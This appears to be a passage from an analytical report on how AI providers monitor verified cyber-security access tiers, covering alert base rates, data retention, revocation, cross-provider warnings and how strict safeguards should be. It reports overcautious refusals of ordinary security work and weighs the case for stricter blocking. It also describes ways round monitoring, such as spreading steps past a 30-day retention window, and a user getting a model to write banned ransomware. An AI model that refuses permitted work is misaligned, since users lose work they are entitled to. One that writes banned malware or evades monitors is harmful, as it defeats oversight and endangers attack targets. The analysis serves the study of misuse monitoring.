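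OpenAI lets businesses that build products on its models attach an identifier for each of their own users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the business's other users. This can help when the business is honest, but a transfer station has no reason to supply accurate identifiers.

### When most alerts are wrong

Suppose a provider has 100,000 approved users, of whom 20 are attackers. Its detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It flags 19 attackers and about 1,000 honest users, so under 2% of the users it flags are attackers.

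This is called the base-rate problem. If b is the share of users who are attackers, t the share of attackers the detector catches, and f the share of honest users it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are right is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

Catching every attacker would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, because only 20 of 1,020 alerts would be, which is still under 2%. Reducing the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to 16%.

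The provider can also add another check or monitor a smaller group. The figures below are invented, like those above:

| Arrangement | Attackers flagged | Honest users flagged | Alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| A person reviews every alert | 17 | 50 | 25% |
| A second signal must agree, with independent errors | 17 | 20 | 46% |
| A second signal must agree, but half the wrongly flagged users trigger it too | 17 | 500 | 3% |
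| A tier of 1,000 users with 5 attackers | 5 | 10 | 32% |

The human reviewers in this example recognise 90% of the attackers and clear 95% of the honest users. At an hour per alert, the work would take one person about six months, and it recurs each time the detector runs. If the detector runs every month and its errors are independent from month to month, it will flag about 11% of honest users at least once in a year.

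The second signal, perhaps a login from an unfamiliar device, catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 2% of honest users. It helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. But a penetration tester who travels to clients may trigger both signals by doing her job. Shared false alarms like these are why the fourth row is much worse than the third.

Making the tier smaller doesn't by itself make its alerts more accurate. A tier of 1,000 with the original proportion of attackers would have 0.2 attackers on average and about ten false alerts, so under 2% of alerts would still be correct. In the last row, a larger share of alerts is correct because attackers are assumed to concentrate in the tier that offers them the most. In either case, a reviewer can spend a whole day on each of ten alerts, which would be impossible with a thousand.

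### Monitoring people who are allowed to write exploits

OpenAI may act against an ordinary account that repeatedly tries to chain exploits together, but this is normal work in Daybreak Red. Even the lower tier, Blue, allows many requests that would look alarming elsewhere. In OpenAI's tests, Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% on proof-of-concept exploit tasks and from 8% to 66% on red-teaming tasks.

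A proof of concept is a basic exploit that shows a flaw is real. Approved testers write them routinely, so an alarm triggered by any exploit would constantly flag legitimate work. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged 10% of professional testers, fewer than one alert in 500 would identify real abuse.

The provider can instead look for work that doesn't fit the user's application. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September approval notice that a recipient posted online, limits the looser safeguards to the uses described in the application. Anthropic may narrow or revoke this access if it finds activity outside those uses.

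This works best when the stated purpose is narrow. A company that applied to analyse malware has no obvious reason to build exploits for a payment system. But the notice's examples of permitted activity include penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, which cover much of what an attacker would ask for. Honest users' work also changes, and someone investigating a break-in may need an exploit to work out how the intruder got in.

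In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) compares the programme to how banks learn a customer's normal activity so they can spot anything unusual. The comparison is helpful, but a tester's activity is less predictable than a shop's weekly takings because the targets change with every client.

Requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft should be easier to judge than requests for an exploit. Honest testers have fewer reasons to make them, so such a request is better evidence of misuse. According to the notice, approved users in September still couldn't use Claude for either purpose.

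### Confidential work and retained data

A provider has to store requests to connect them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Each might look like a single odd request, but the attempt becomes clear when they are viewed together.

Many companies had bought access on the condition that Anthropic wouldn't keep their data, an arrangement known as zero data retention. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its Mythos-class models. Its staff can't read the data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in cases such as when an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping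 it.

A patient attacker can exploit the time limit. If he spreads six harmless-looking steps evenly over six months, a 30-day window will hold only one or two of them at any time. A reputation score that counts only recent conduct has the same weakness.

Customers have good reasons to object to retention. A testing firm's requests may describe flaws that its client hasn't fixed, and those descriptions would be valuable to a thief. Banks and other regulated businesses also have rules about who may see certain information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of them wanted their own staff, not Anthropic's, to review flagged material.

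The Cyber Verification Program lets some organisations keep their exemptions from data retention, so some users with looser safeguards leave no record that Anthropic can search later. Organisations that use Amazon Bedrock can currently join only if they have an exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the programme normally requires.

Both companies have designed systems that let the customer hold the logs. In Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated monitoring checks a rolling period of activity for misuse and stolen credentials and sends alerts to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to review them. The system was not yet generally available in early December. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's Private Safety Processing shows OpenAI's staff only the category and severity of an alert,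 which they can use to decide whether to act, while the customer gets the full details.

How well these systems work depends on who is misusing the account. A bank that receives an alert about a stolen login or a rogue employee will want to investigate, and it knows more about its staff than the AI company does. But if the firm is a front, the alerts go to the people behind the misuse. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI also receives a signal. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention an equivalent.

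OpenAI partly closes the gap where it matters most by requiring Private Safety Processing for any zero-retention project that uses GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest cyber model.

Investigating an alert without reading the requests is still difficult. An honest customer who wants to appeal may have to show OpenAI the confidential work the system was meant to protect. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals among the unsolved challenges in a talk summary, along with software updates and which parts of the system each side has to trust (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*).

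### What revocation can't undo

A provider can respond to an alert without banning the user. OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, make the model refuse more of its requests, or remove only the most dangerous capabilities. It suspends or bans accounts in more serious cases. The milder steps are useful when most alerts are wrong, since honest users would much rather answer a question about their work than lose access, but they also give a real attacker more time.

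Revoking access stops future use but can't take back what the user already has. If a criminal gets a working exploit for attacking a hospital before losing his account, he still has the exploit. But he loses the model's help in fixing it if it fails, and someone might identify the hospital from the logs in time to warn it.

Late revocation still helps against distillation, because the attacker needs replies in bulk. An attacker who wanted ten million replies and had collected four million when the provider closed his accounts has less than half the number he wanted. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so a slow response can be harmful in distillation cases too.

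A provider can prevent a single harmful reply only by blocking it before the user receives it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has classifiers that monitor patterns inside the model while it writes an answer. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. This avoids the delay of an investigation, but it doesn't solve the dual-use problem.

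Providers can also withdraw access because of their own errors. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. Its help page doesn't explain the fault or give the number of people affected.

### Warning other providers

A banned attacker can try another company, so providers have reason to warn each other. After the February campaigns, Anthropic began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. These could include the internet addresses or servers behind a group of accounts.

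These warnings lose value as attackers replace their accounts and servers. A warning that names a person would last longer but could do more harm if it were wrong. In the base-rate example, a provider that shared every alert would send its competitors the names of 19 attackers and about 1,000 honest people. Sharing only the cases reviewers had confirmed would reduce that to 17 attackers and 50 honest people, so most of the people named would still be innocent. A company that receives a warning should therefore treat it as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for a ban.

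Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described a shared list of people who failed verification or lost access to a cyber tier.

### What users report

Helton, who does red team work, ran into both kinds of error within days in April 2026. Claude blocked him when he asked about new configuration options in Git, a common tool for managing code. He applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was approved a few days later, with a warning that ransomware was still off limits. He then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware anyway. He concluded that the verification "wasn't exactly robust" and that the ban on ransomware was more of a suggestion than a hard control.

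This is one person's account of a programme that Anthropic has since replaced. Helton doesn't report whether the ransomware would have worked or whether Anthropic noticed later. He was an honest applicant, so the failure was in the safeguards that should have applied after his approval, not in the approval itself.

Other users have complained mainly about being blocked. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, returned an error when a developer asked it to analyse its own source code. Tim Becker, a critic in the article, argued that such blocks mostly affect defenders, because serious attackers run models on their own machines and wouldn't reveal a valuable flaw to Anthropic. That is plausible for the most secretive attackers, but Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including sophisticated cyberattacks, so some attackers do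 take the risk.

Both companies warn verified users that they may still get refusals on legitimate work, and Anthropic gives them a form to report these. In an earlier version of its guidance, Anthropic also said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

### What the companies haven't published

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts across its whole service in the second half of 2025, up from 690,000 in the first half (Anthropic, 2025). Users filed about 52,000 appeals in the second half, and Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans.

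More than 0.1% of the bans may have been mistakes. There were fewer than 4 appeals for every 100 bans, and some honest users may have given up without appealing. An account farmer would probably open another account instead of appealing. The figures also include bans for other reasons, such as signing up from an unsupported country, and they predate the Cyber Verification Program.

When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, it said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms across all sessions. It is also compatible with frequent false alarms for security researchers. If 1% of sessions involved security work and the safeguards wrongly blocked half of those, the wrongly blocked sessions would add only 0.5 percentage points to the overall figure.

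OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases from real use and artificial ones. These tests help OpenAI compare versions of the monitor, but they don't show how often it wrongly flags ordinary work in Daybreak.

Neither company appears to have published how many people its verified cyber tiers have approved, how many later lost access for misuse, how long that took, or how often the monitoring was wrong. There also doesn't seem to be a public independent audit of either programme's approvals and revocations. Without this information, the lack of known abuse is only weak evidence that the checks work.

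An auditor could find out more by copying the investigators who used invented companies to apply for radioactive material licences. With the provider's consent, the auditor could submit a mix of honest and fake applications, then have some approved accounts imitate an attacker in a controlled setting. This would measure how many fake applicants gained access and how long they kept it. A few dozen attempts would give only a rough estimate, but a better one than what is public now.

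### How strict to be

The provider can usually make its detector stricter or more lenient. Suppose a more lenient setting catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users. Among the same 100,000 users, it flags 16 attackers and 100 honest users, while the original setting flags 19 and 1,000. The original setting therefore catches three more attackers but flags 900 more honest users, or 300 for each extra attacker.

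Suspending everyone flagged is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the wrongful suspensions cause. Suppose an attack on a hospital would cost $5 million. Preventing it would justify 300 wrongful suspensions if each did less than about $16,700 of damage. A tester who loses a week's work probably loses less than that, so the stricter setting looks reasonable. But if only one attacker in ten loses access before getting what he needs, the limit falls to about $1,670, and the case for strictness is much weaker.

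Providers face the same choice when deciding whom to admit and what to block. For Fable 5.1, a more capable model than Fable 5, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. Providers can reverse an overcautious block later, but they can't undo a successful attack.

The main argument against strictness is that it hurts some users more than others. A large bank can call its account team when something goes wrong. An individual who fails OpenAI's verification may get another attempt, but support staff can't override or explain the decision. Individuals can't apply for the upper tiers. Daybreak isn't available in every region, so some defenders can't qualify even with good records.

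Turning these people away also harms others. An unpaid volunteer may maintain software that thousands of hospitals use. If she can't check whether a reported flaw is real, she may fix it later or not at all. Meanwhile, an attacker who has been refused may still have a freely available model that is capable enough for the attack.

In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, which should help those that can't afford the models. But the credits don't loosen any of Claude's safeguards, so a volunteer whose work is blocked would still need to pass verification or get the results from someone who has.
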